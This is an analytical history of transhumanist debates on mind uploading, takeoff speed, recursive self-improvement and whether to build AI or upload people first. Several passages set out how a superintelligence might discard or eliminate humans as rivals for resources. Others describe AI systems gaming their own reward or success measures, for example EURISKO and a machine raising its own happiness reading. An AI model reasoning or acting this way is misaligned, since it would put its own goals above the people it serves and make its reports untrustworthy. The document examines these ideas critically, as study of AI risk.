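Other members hoped that gradual replacement would avoid the problem. Moravec's surgeon replaced the brain a clump at a time. Moravec also suggested running a cable between the brain's two halves and connecting it to a computer, which would learn from the traffic and take over as the brain wore out. One list member argued in November 1996 that moving small pieces, and checking each before deleting the old one, would preserve a single stream of consciousness. Newstrom preferred this method because there would be only one person at any time. He accepted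 that it ruled out backups, since a backup would be someone else.

Finney asked whether such a person, once a program, would insist on moving to a better computer one line of code at a time. If not, it is hard to see why the first move had to be slow. In a December 2000 discussion, one member favoured going slowly for the "strictly practical" reason that small faults could be caught before they became large.

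The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick rejected copying even though he accepted that a computer could be conscious and that an observer might not be able to tell a copy from the original. He would go "kicking and screaming" if someone had to destroy him after making the copy, unless he stayed in continuous mental connection with it. It mattered to him that both the body and its brain processes continued.

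The philosopher David Chalmers separates two questions in *Mind Uploading* (2014), whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Hanson's wage argument doesn't depend on either answer, because a copy that does the lawyers' work lowers their wages even if it is a different person or feels nothing. The identity question affects only whether the person who pays to be uploaded survives.

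People also could not settle the matter by waiting to ask the uploads. Those who agreed with Finney would volunteer and make copies of themselves, while those who agreed with Newstrom would decline, so nearly every upload would report that copying preserves the self, whether or not it does.

### *The Age of Em* and the order of events

Hanson (2016) expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em*. He calls uploads "ems", short for emulations, and gives figures for much that he had left open in the essay.

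| | 1994 essay | 2016 book |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The lowest that capable uploads will accept | Within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once 1,000 people have been scanned |
| Who gets the work | Perhaps copies of the first few dozen uploads | Mostly 1,000 "clans", each made up of one person's copies |
| Growth | As fast as the economy can absorb new workers | The economy doubles every few weeks |
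| Length of a copy's life | Possibly very long, with backups | Usually one short task |
| Ordinary humans | Rich if they own assets, but marginal | Comfortable "on the margins" |

The biggest change is in the copies' lives. In the book, an em typically makes a copy at the start of the working day and ends or retires it by evening. Hanson wrote that ems would see such a copy as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember. Finney had made a similar point in August 1998, when he wrote that he thought he could get used to pushing a "self-terminate button" if a very recent copy was continuing, since he already lost his last drowsy thoughts every night when he fell asleep.

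The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson took the ems' humanity for granted. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that if Hanson were neutral on whether ems are human, about half of Hanson's book would be about biological humans, who get roughly 2% of it. For anyone who doubts that a copy is a person, or the same person as the original, the main question is what happens to those biological humans.

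Hanson's timetable also suggests that uploading would only postpone obsolescence. In 1994 he expected the upload era to end when AI became affordable or people learned to redesign brains, and Moravec's competition could then begin. In the book, he expects the era to last a year or two by the calendar. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, but a biological human would barely have time to adjust. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson has argued that ems wouldn't end the era much sooner by studying their own brains, because even programmers learn little from reading someone else's tangled code.

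All this requires uploads to arrive before human-level AI. Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. In a talk on the book, he said that veteran AI researchers usually estimate their field has come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, which implies a wait of two to four centuries. AI has since moved far faster. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* project. One of the project's leaders finds human-scale emulation plausible within a lifetime. But a neuroscientist whose essay appears in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be "shocked" to see it within a century, and notes that nobody can yet replace a single real neuron with an artificial one. Hanson was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM* (2026),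 a talk for the Foresight Institute.

The wage argument holds whether uploads or AI come first, because it applies to any worker that people can copy cheaply. An AI lawyer wouldn't need $2,000 a year to make its life worth living, so wages could fall to the cost of the hardware. Hanson suggested in a 1994 footnote that computers might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer. His advice was the same whichever came first, to own something besides the ability to work. But he assumed AI would be "loyal" when he described its benefits.

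## The 1998 debate on the Extropians list: how fast would change come?

Hanson's wage argument holds whether the copies arrive in a month or over a century, but speed matters far more to anyone who hopes to prepare. Vinge had suggested that the human era might be over within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, and in 1998 Hanson set out to have that idea properly examined. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that earlier conversations had ranged too widely to examine any one point for long. He chose 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's Singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. For two weeks from 6 September, anyone on the Extropians list could join in.

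Moravec, Drexler, Minsky and Good were on the list but sent no comments. The commenters included three science-fiction writers, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Bostrom, More, and Yudkowsky, who turned 19 during the debate.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years. The second was that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than anything before it. He noticed that people usually objected to the first claim because they doubted that machines could match humans at all. Most commenters in this debate accepted the first claim and objected to the second.

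### What insects can predict about people

A common defense of the second claim was that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to insects. Hal Finney thought this comparison underrated insects. An insect doesn't understand humans, but it probably doesn't understand anything, so Finney asked whether its simple model of the world makes correct predictions about humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, and some people try to catch butterflies, so its model of humans works in this respect. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. Finney concluded that humans might predict a few simple things about their successors without coming close to understanding them.

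The butterfly's rule works because large animals have been catching butterflies for millions of years. It doesn't protect the butterfly from pesticide or a farmer ploughing up the meadow. People have no experience with superhuman minds, so their rules of thumb could fail in exactly the cases where failure would be worst.

Hanson instead drew the line at abstract thought. He argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly, but that people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. Damien Sullivan compared the gap between human and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The bigger machine is faster and can hold more, but the smaller one could follow the same reasoning with enough time and data. The time required may be a problem, though, because someone who needs a year to understand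 a decision that a machine made in a second would understand it too late to object.

Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for at least three things: extremely fast progress, the creation of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. He expected the first two and doubted the third. If the third were true, he argued, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could know what effect their actions would have. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that it would keep whatever values its creators had given it, unless they made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of turning the universe into park benches, but that nobody would choose to build one.

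Mike Lorrey, another list member, thought the singularity was a horizon, which moves away as one walks towards it. As people's intelligence grew, they would see further, and would always think of themselves as ordinary humans with something stranger ahead. Vinge replied that calling it a horizon assumes that the person walking towards it stays the same person. He pointed out that a four-cell embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely been enhanced.

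Lorrey's picture is comforting only for people who keep up, because the horizon recedes only for them. He expected anyone more than a few software generations behind to become obsolete at work and in the wider culture, though he thought there would always be "niches and reservations" for them.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" for unknowability, only an intuition. He now found it increasingly plausible that a milder view was right, and that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Hanson had asked him to rebuke fans who treated the Singularity as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge didn't rebuke anyone, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

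### Superintelligences that already exist

Sullivan suggested on 13 September that, as far as superhuman accomplishments went, "the Singularity happened already". He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produced both. The market economy could assemble thousands of minds into a temporary organisation, send a few people to the Moon, and then dissolve the organisation and reuse the parts. A chief executive was an ordinary human who made decisions after a superhuman amount of preparation by others. Connecting brains directly would transform the lives of the people involved, but from above it would look like a more efficient company.

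Vinge had some sympathy for this. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, reminded the list that the cause in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to be not advanced AI but a telepathy-like technology that was joining everyone into one mind. Vinge now took seriously a scenario he called Metaman, in which people and machines gradually combine into a single global organism. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had said this happened centuries ago.

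But Sullivan's companies consist of people. However clever a company becomes, it still needs employees, and its success gives them work. A machine that replaced those employees would affect them very differently, even if measured output rose only modestly. Companies also can't make their members think faster, which was the subject of the rest of the debate.

### A surge or a singularity

Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, because human-level intelligence already existed in humans, and cognitive scientists had not managed to make themselves any smarter. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he argued, it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly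 improved.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because a program can change its own code and restore the old version if the result is worse, while a neuroscientist can't do the same with the connections in her own brain. Yudkowsky took up More's argument in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a long web page that began as a response to the other commenters and also expanded on his own 1,500-word comment. More's second argument is harder to dismiss. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford made a similar point in one sentence, saying that a small term for resistance in an equation is enough to stop a quantity from growing to infinity, and that there is always some resistance in the real world.

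Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, distrusted the choice of trend. People had once extrapolated population and then energy use, he wrote, and both had slowed down. They next extrapolated expansion into space, but switched to computing power before that trend had time to slow. Chislenko had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also argued that if researchers could model a small insect's mind today, computers a million times faster might produce "a lot of very fast insects".

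On 7 September Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that the timing was the only part of Vinge's position that most thoughtful people would reject. Given a billion years, almost anyone would agree that humanity's descendants might create superhuman AI and a world nobody can now imagine. Vinge expected the AI within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that. His main reason was still his 1993 comparison with evolution, in which faster simulation means faster progress. Hanson saw two problems:

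- Over the past hundred thousand years, progress had sped up enormously while the human brain ran at the same speed.
- Over the past century, computers had become vastly faster, but progress had barely sped up.

Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to matter. Human brains did nearly all of the world's thinking in 1998, so even a huge improvement in computers added little to the total. In a few decades computers might do most of it, and the total would then grow as fast as they did. Hanson replied that this would mean a doubling perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. It would still be extraordinary, since the world economy at the time took roughly twenty years to double, and one that doubled every two years would grow 32-fold in a decade.

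### Yudkowsky's four years

Hanson looked for a proper argument for explosive growth, and the closest he could find was a passage in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on Yudkowsky's website. Yudkowsky revised the essay for years, and a May 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens with the question "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

The calculation starts with computers that double in speed every two years. Around 2035, by Yudkowsky's estimate, they can do the work of human researchers and take over designing faster computers. Their first doubling takes two years, just as it did for people. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year, and the doubling after that takes six months.

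| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 times |

If the first doubling of computing power took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and computing power would then be infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

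Real computing power would never become infinite, if only because someone has to manufacture the new chips. If manufacturing took at least a month for every doubling, however fast the designers worked, there would be no singularity in the mathematical sense. But computing power could still double twelve times a year, growing about 4,000-fold, which is fast enough to be worrying.

A better objection is that each doubling may be harder to achieve than the one before. Then the calendar time won't halve at every step. The total depends on how long each doubling takes compared with the previous one:

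| Each doubling takes | Time until the runaway |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 4 years |
| Three quarters as long | 8 years |
| Nine tenths as long | 20 years |
| Just as long | Never |

The argument depends on each step being shorter than the last by some steady proportion, not on Yudkowsky's exact numbers. Nobody in 1998 had measured whether this was true for machines that did research.

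### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

On 18 September, Hanson tried to test against history the idea that more thinking makes computers improve faster. He asked whose thinking counts. It might be everyone's, but humanity had grown for thousands of years without improving computer hardware at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a proportional fall in the doubling time. Perhaps only hardware researchers' thinking counted, but their number had also grown over the previous half century, again without a proportional fall in the doubling time, though Hanson asked whether anyone had the figures. He didn't expect that hiring twice as many researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

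Hanson's figures show what happened when more people were added, so they probably understate what the faster minds in Yudkowsky's example could do. Two researchers have to explain their ideas to each other and may waste time on the same experiment, whereas one researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes sooner. The figures do support the suspicion that the problems had been getting harder, since a growing workforce had only kept up the old pace. Hanson said the same about tools in his original comment, where he wrote that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but "their design tasks got harder".

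Sullivan objected that human designers already had help from computers in 1998. Engineers used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the historical trend already included part of the feedback. He expected more feedback to produce steady exponential growth and saw no reason to expect an explosion.

Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had written the passage to introduce the idea of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood, because nothing guaranteed that the old doubling time would continue or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He thought real progress would be faster, since the example left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He meant the example to show that once machines can influence the speed of progress, the history of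 human progress is no longer a guide to how fast it will be.

That is a fair use of an example, but it gave Hanson little to examine. Yudkowsky's other reason was personal. He wrote that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an AI with superhuman technological abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never got those resources, so the claim went untested.

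### A few big insights or many small ones

The quarrel about speed reflected a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky planned to build what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out fairly simple and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He expected it to stall for a while, make a breakthrough and then improve rapidly, because he saw the history of AI as a few big successes in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". His examples included neural networks and the program EURISKO.

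Hanson had worked in AI and remembered it differently. If half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, he wrote on 10 September, someone could put them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as an expert, which he thought was obviously false. Doug Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had decided that the big discoveries were mostly over and had moved on to CYC, a project to collect enormous numbers of small facts. Yudkowsky also argued that nothing in nature had ever improved itself in the way a seed AI would. Hanson replied that human cultures had, by changing what adults teach children. Breakthroughs such as language seemed to have raised the rate of growth, but the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, hadn't gone up a hundredfold in a few years.

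AI researchers have since settled part of this, and neither man was entirely right. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. The core of that method would fit on Hanson's page, and it grew out of the neural networks on Yudkowsky's list. But the data supplies a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, like those Lenat's staff were typing in by hand. No seed AI has appeared that could become superhuman by rewriting a small program without all that data.

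### Vinge's bets and Hanson's concession

Hanson wanted to limit the discussion to Vinge's version of the Singularity, to avoid what he called "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, thought the subject should be "*Earth's* Singularity" rather than a concept. He argued that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and that people could debate it usefully only by picking a particular model of how it might happen. Otherwise they would be "battling analogies", which he thought never settles anything. He also said that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, as one notices an approaching event, rather than invented it.

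Hanson wrote on 17 September that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person willing to defend sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept as evidence, and suggested the growth of cities, animal learning and several others. If none counted, he wanted Yudkowsky to state his theory briefly and say what could support it. These requests were reasonable but awkward for Yudkowsky, because a theory about something that has never happened will always have little direct evidence.

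Vinge made his most specific contribution on 15 September, when he ranked the possibilities from most to least likely. A takeoff here is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far greater, "hard" if it is very fast and "soft" if it is gradual.

1. A very hard takeoff, in a system made of many small, closely connected processors.
2. No Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.
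3. Intelligence amplification, tied with the gradual merger he called Metaman.

Vinge called betting on this "really foolish", and his top two entries are nearly opposites. He hoped to be wrong about the first, because a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer". The deadliest case he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries spying on each other's projects and taking ever bigger chances in the final hours.

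He explained the second possibility with a mock law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each thousandfold improvement in computers would add only the same amount to what programs could do, so software could improve slowly for decades while hardware improved quickly.

Vinge also told readers how to judge whether the Singularity was coming. If engineers continued to specify exactly what large programs did, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in the terms they use for animals. This was an unusually good forecast. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step, began to win major image-recognition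 contests in 2012, fourteen years later.

Hanson had hoped for an argument about speed, but on 16 September he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when there were superhuman minds. Hanson thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast weren't part of the concept, and that Vinge wouldn't defend them. He was right about the speed, for which Vinge had offered only an analogy with evolution. He was a little hard on the rest, because Vinge had also listed warning signs that later readers could check.

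Yudkowsky summed up the two weeks of debate in mock-biblical verse. Every speaker in it sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession, nobody changes his mind, and at the end "they are still debating."

### The 2008 rematch

Ten years later, in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, in dozens of posts on Overcoming Bias, about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They held a live debate in 2011, and Yudkowsky followed it with a technical report in 2013.

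By this time Hanson and Yudkowsky had made their disagreement more precise. Hanson expected improvements to come from many companies, which would sell or license their advances and copy each other's, so that no single project got far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that one project might improve its own AI so quickly that the rest of the world wouldn't matter. Anders Sandberg, one of the 1998 commenters, had already asked how small a group could be and still keep developing on its own. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy, because any large project needs specialists from many fields.

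Yudkowsky also gave a better answer to the historical evidence in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagined giving the engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from 2018, or making them go back to computers from 1998. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to seventeen with the newer computers, or nineteen with the older ones. At the pace of the day, computers became about a hundred times faster every ten years, so by his guess, computers a hundred times faster would save the engineers only one month in eighteen.

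This concedes most of what Hanson and Sullivan had said about tools. If every doubling shortened the next one by so little, the runaway would be about 175 years away. But when the researchers run on the computers, a faster chip speeds up everything they do. The historical evidence covers only people with better tools, not researchers who run on computers.

### AI research by AI, late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research, and outsiders could finally look for the feedback. One place to look was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, partly so that companies could use it to agree on limits.

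In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They compared 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

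The bend in the chart may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of Yudkowsky's series. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. One of the company's leaders had described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the chart may show a backlog of human work, along with computers that the company hadn't been able to use properly, and doesn't prove that research was speeding up.

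Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) raises the same problem when presenting Anthropic's loss curve. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), METR has since noted that broader capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss.

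The evidence from Anthropic is more direct. METR spent months inside the company and concluded that since October 2025 its models had been improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

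Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a twofold speed-up would imply for the researchers:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding algorithms takes researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the pace rises only with the square root of the work. The researchers must then get four to nine times as much done.
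3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure has to keep rising. Cotra's guess for today is about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same result by hiring more people, however many. Hanson's 1998 figures couldn't capture this difference between speeding up researchers and adding more of them. But the second and third steps also support him. By Cotra's square-root rule, doubling the number of researchers would cut a two-year doubling time to about seventeen months, well short of halving it.

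Whether the speed-up will feed on itself is a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. One doubling of the pace can't show that the speed-up feeds on itself, because that depends on whether the next doubling takes less time. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. That looks more like one of Yudkowsky's big successes, found by humans, than like machines improving themselves.

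## The 1999 dispute: upload people first or build AI first?

In July and August 1999, Yudkowsky and den Otter argued on the Extropians list about what kind of mind should come first. Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload themselves before anyone built a superintelligent AI, while Yudkowsky wanted the AI as soon as possible. If the Singularity came as fast as Yudkowsky expected, nobody would get a second chance to make this choice.

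Paul Hughes (1999) started a separate thread for the argument, *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, and quoted den Otter's opening statement from the day before, which called building an AI and hoping for its kindness "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Hughes agreed, and complained that supporters of Vinge's intelligence amplification (IA) were a minority on a list whose members worshipped Moravec and Minsky. Within an hour, Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about people who wanted to slow the Singularity down.

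The two sides were closer on intelligence amplification (IA) than the thread's title suggests. Den Otter explained that by "uploading" he meant the whole range of implants and enhancements that would make brains "more efficient and less organic". He did not mean scanning a brain, which he thought would produce only a copy. Yudkowsky also approved of enhancing brains and had written a guide to it. He objected only to waiting for people to turn themselves into superintelligences when a program might become one decades earlier.

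### Den Otter's selfish superintelligence

Den Otter thought a superintelligence would find people slow, predictable and messy, and would respect them about as much as people respect ants. In a reply to Max More on 1 August, den Otter gave reasons for expecting it to do worse than ignore them. With a premise from his other posts, the argument runs like this:

1. Whatever a mind wants, it has to survive to get it, and survival is easier with more control over its surroundings.
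2. Humans cooperate because each of them is weak. A mind that can add hardware and redesign itself at will doesn't need partners, so other minds are worth nothing to it.
3. Other minds also use up resources, and some may want to harm it. Their value is therefore less than nothing.
4. A rational superintelligence will limit the number of its possible rivals. Humans are possible rivals, because they could upload themselves or build another AI.

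More argued that this was a mistake about economics. By the same reasoning, he said, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competing with them, and Americans should fear a richer Africa instead of welcoming its ideas and goods. He thought even very powerful minds would gain from exchange. Den Otter answered that this stops being true above a certain level of power. Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter on this point. He told another member, Phil Osborn, that cooperation has no inherent efficiencies, since two similar minds do much of the same work twice.

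Den Otter had the stronger argument in this exchange. More's examples all involve people of roughly equal ability who can't easily replace one another. A company buys a part from a supplier only while that costs less than making the part itself. Similarly, a superintelligence that could turn the same materials and energy into a better worker would have no economic reason to keep a human one.

Den Otter's theory is a problem for his own plan, because if rational minds get rid of their rivals, uploaded people will too. He hoped that several new superintelligences would compromise rather than fight, but he admitted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". If a lasting compromise is rational, then More was right that powerful minds can live with equals; otherwise, the members of den Otter's group would be in great danger from one another.

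In a long reply on 1 August, Yudkowsky attacked the first step of den Otter's argument. He pointed out that survival helps with most goals but not all, since someone who wants to maximize human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on the headquarters of people opposed to that goal. He accused den Otter of moving from "most goals" to "all goals", then treating survival as an end in itself, and then as the only rational end. Den Otter had already conceded that survival was an "auxiliary goal".

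The logic of the objection is sound, but den Otter didn't need the stronger claims. If survival and resources help with *most* goals, then most superintelligences will compete with people for resources, whatever their ultimate goals. AI safety researchers now call this instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky later became one of its best-known advocates. In a list of theses that Caplan (2016) reproduces and answers, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could hurt people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Den Otter had made the same point on 22 July 1999, writing that an AI might be "using our atoms for something more useful".

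### Yudkowsky's coin flip

Yudkowsky agreed that people would be "bugs" to a superintelligence and that it would have no use for love, honour or loyalty. But on 28 July he wrote that "altruism is the default state of intelligence" and that selfishness "takes *work*". He argued that people favour themselves because evolution built that bias into their brains, and that a program wouldn't have it unless somebody wrote it in. By this reasoning, den Otter was the one imagining a machine with human emotions.

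Yudkowsky used "altruism" to mean doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, rather than kindness. He claimed that a reasoning system could start without any goals and still choose between options, as long as it assumed that one was better than the others. But knowing that one of two options is better gives no reason to pick either one in particular. Yudkowsky's solution in his own case was to create a mind clever enough to find out which was better. A program could perhaps do the same, though it would need some idea of what counts as evidence about right and wrong. When the two men argued again the following March, den Otter predicted that a system without goals "will just sit on its ass for all eternity".

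Den Otter proposed seeking pleasure instead, with survival as a means to it, until something better came along. Yudkowsky thought this confused the goal with a measure of success. People feel happy when they achieve things, so a machine whose goal was happiness might simply raise its own happiness reading. The program EURISKO had done something similar when one of its rules credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

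A superintelligence that did what was right would let people survive only if their survival was right. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether it was, and put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%. His main evidence was the lack of any sign of alien superintelligences. Some galaxies are much older than ours, so he expected superintelligences to have appeared long ago. If they wanted matter, he would expect them to have consumed the Earth, and if they were kind, to have sent robots to help. He couldn't think of motives that would explain why they had done neither. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species, which would explain the absence, but Yudkowsky was 95% sure that they weren't.

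Not knowing which of two things is true doesn't make each of them 50% likely. If Yudkowsky had divided the possibilities into kind, hostile and indifferent machines, the same reasoning would have put the chance of kind machines at one in three. He admitted that the number meant little. He wrote that it was 30% some days, 10% on others and 70% on others, and that "you might as well split the difference".

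### One per cent against ten

Yudkowsky thought that even his worst guess favoured AI. His calculation of 25 July, which Hughes quoted the next day, has three figures:

- The chance that a given person will be among the first six to upload is one in a billion, or six places for six billion people.
- An extremely optimistic estimate for den Otter is 1%.
- An extremely pessimistic estimate of the chance that AIs will be benevolent is 10%.

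From the ratio of ten to one, Yudkowsky concluded that it was "10 times better to concentrate on AI". Hughes accepted the first two figures but asked why anyone should expect AIs to be benevolent at all.

Den Otter asked why there should be only six places. He would have been happy with 600 or 6,000, as long as everyone uploaded at the same moment, and he argued that if half of all serious transhumanists joined in, each would have a better than 1% chance. Extra places would raise each person's chance of being uploaded, but they would improve the chance of surviving only if the truce held. If the uploads fought until one was left, each member of a group of 6,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of being the survivor.

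The 10% chance also applies to everybody, while the 1% chance applies to only one person. Yudkowsky thought being first had little value anyway. If the first uploads stayed charitable, it would be safer to go second, after others had tested the dangerous procedure on themselves. If becoming a superintelligence destroyed a person's charity, it would probably destroy so much else that den Otter would no longer be the same person. Going first would therefore help only someone who lost all compassion but remained the same person. Den Otter thought this could happen. He said he had changed enormously since he was two, five and twelve, and that only the continuity of his consciousness mattered to him, which returns to the list's old argument about copies.

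A bigger gap in the calculation is that it treats uploading and AI as alternatives. Den Otter wanted to try uploading first and keep AI for use "after all else has failed". That plan gives a 1% chance of success with uploading and, in the other 99% of cases, a 10% chance with AI. The total is 10.9%, slightly better than the 10% from going straight to AI. Den Otter wrote that if uploading didn't work, "well, nothing lost, eh?" Yudkowsky replied that they would lose time, which he said they didn't have.

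The table shows how much the delay before AI matters. The last column gives the extra risk of a fatal disaster that this delay would have to cause for the two plans to be equally good.

| Chance that uploading works | Chance that AI is benevolent | AI at once | Uploading first, then AI | Break-even risk from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
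| 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figures, building AI immediately is the better plan if trying to upload people first adds more than 9 percentage points to the risk of disaster. With his real estimate of 50%, an increase of one point is enough. The factor of ten therefore does little to decide the question on its own, and his conclusion depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

When they resumed the argument in March 2000, Yudkowsky put the chance of a "Sysop", a single AI that would keep the peace among all other minds, at 30% or more, and any one person's chance of uploading without it at 0.1% or less. He told den Otter to consider only which number was larger. By his estimates, AI's advantage had grown from 10 times to 300 times in eight months. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that the 0.1% followed from having one winner in a group of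 a thousand, and "30% I pulled out of thin air." Den Otter pointed out that the Sysop's real chance might then be less than 0.1%.

### The machine that kills nine users in ten

Den Otter also had a simpler reply to the original calculation, asking whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed him 90% of the time and gave him "total, unprecedented bliss" the other 10%. He thought a rational person would look for better odds. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter's alternative was a machine that worked only 1% of the time.

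That answer is right for someone who has to get into one of the two machines, but den Otter was asking why anyone should get in yet. A 2008 post on the economics site Econlib offered readers a similar gamble, in which they would live forever with probability *p* and otherwise die at once, without pain. The writer thought standard decision theory recommended taking the gamble even when *p* was tiny, but couldn't easily accept anything below one in three. One of the first commenters would have taken it at very long odds.

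The theory recommends entering the machine because, for someone with 40 good years left, a 10% chance of living more than 400 years is worth more on average than staying outside. This assumes that every additional century is worth as much as the first, which people who refuse the gamble may reasonably deny. A person who enters the machine also risks only their own life, while whoever builds a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show that not building one would also be fatal.

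### The argument against delay

Yudkowsky thought it would be, because of molecular nanotechnology. On 23 July he predicted that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. On that schedule, Den Otter's group would have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology for 45 years, stop everyone from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that the group needed only the first wave of uploads, so it would have to hold off war for 25 years and AI for 20. He called this "still very hard, but feasible".

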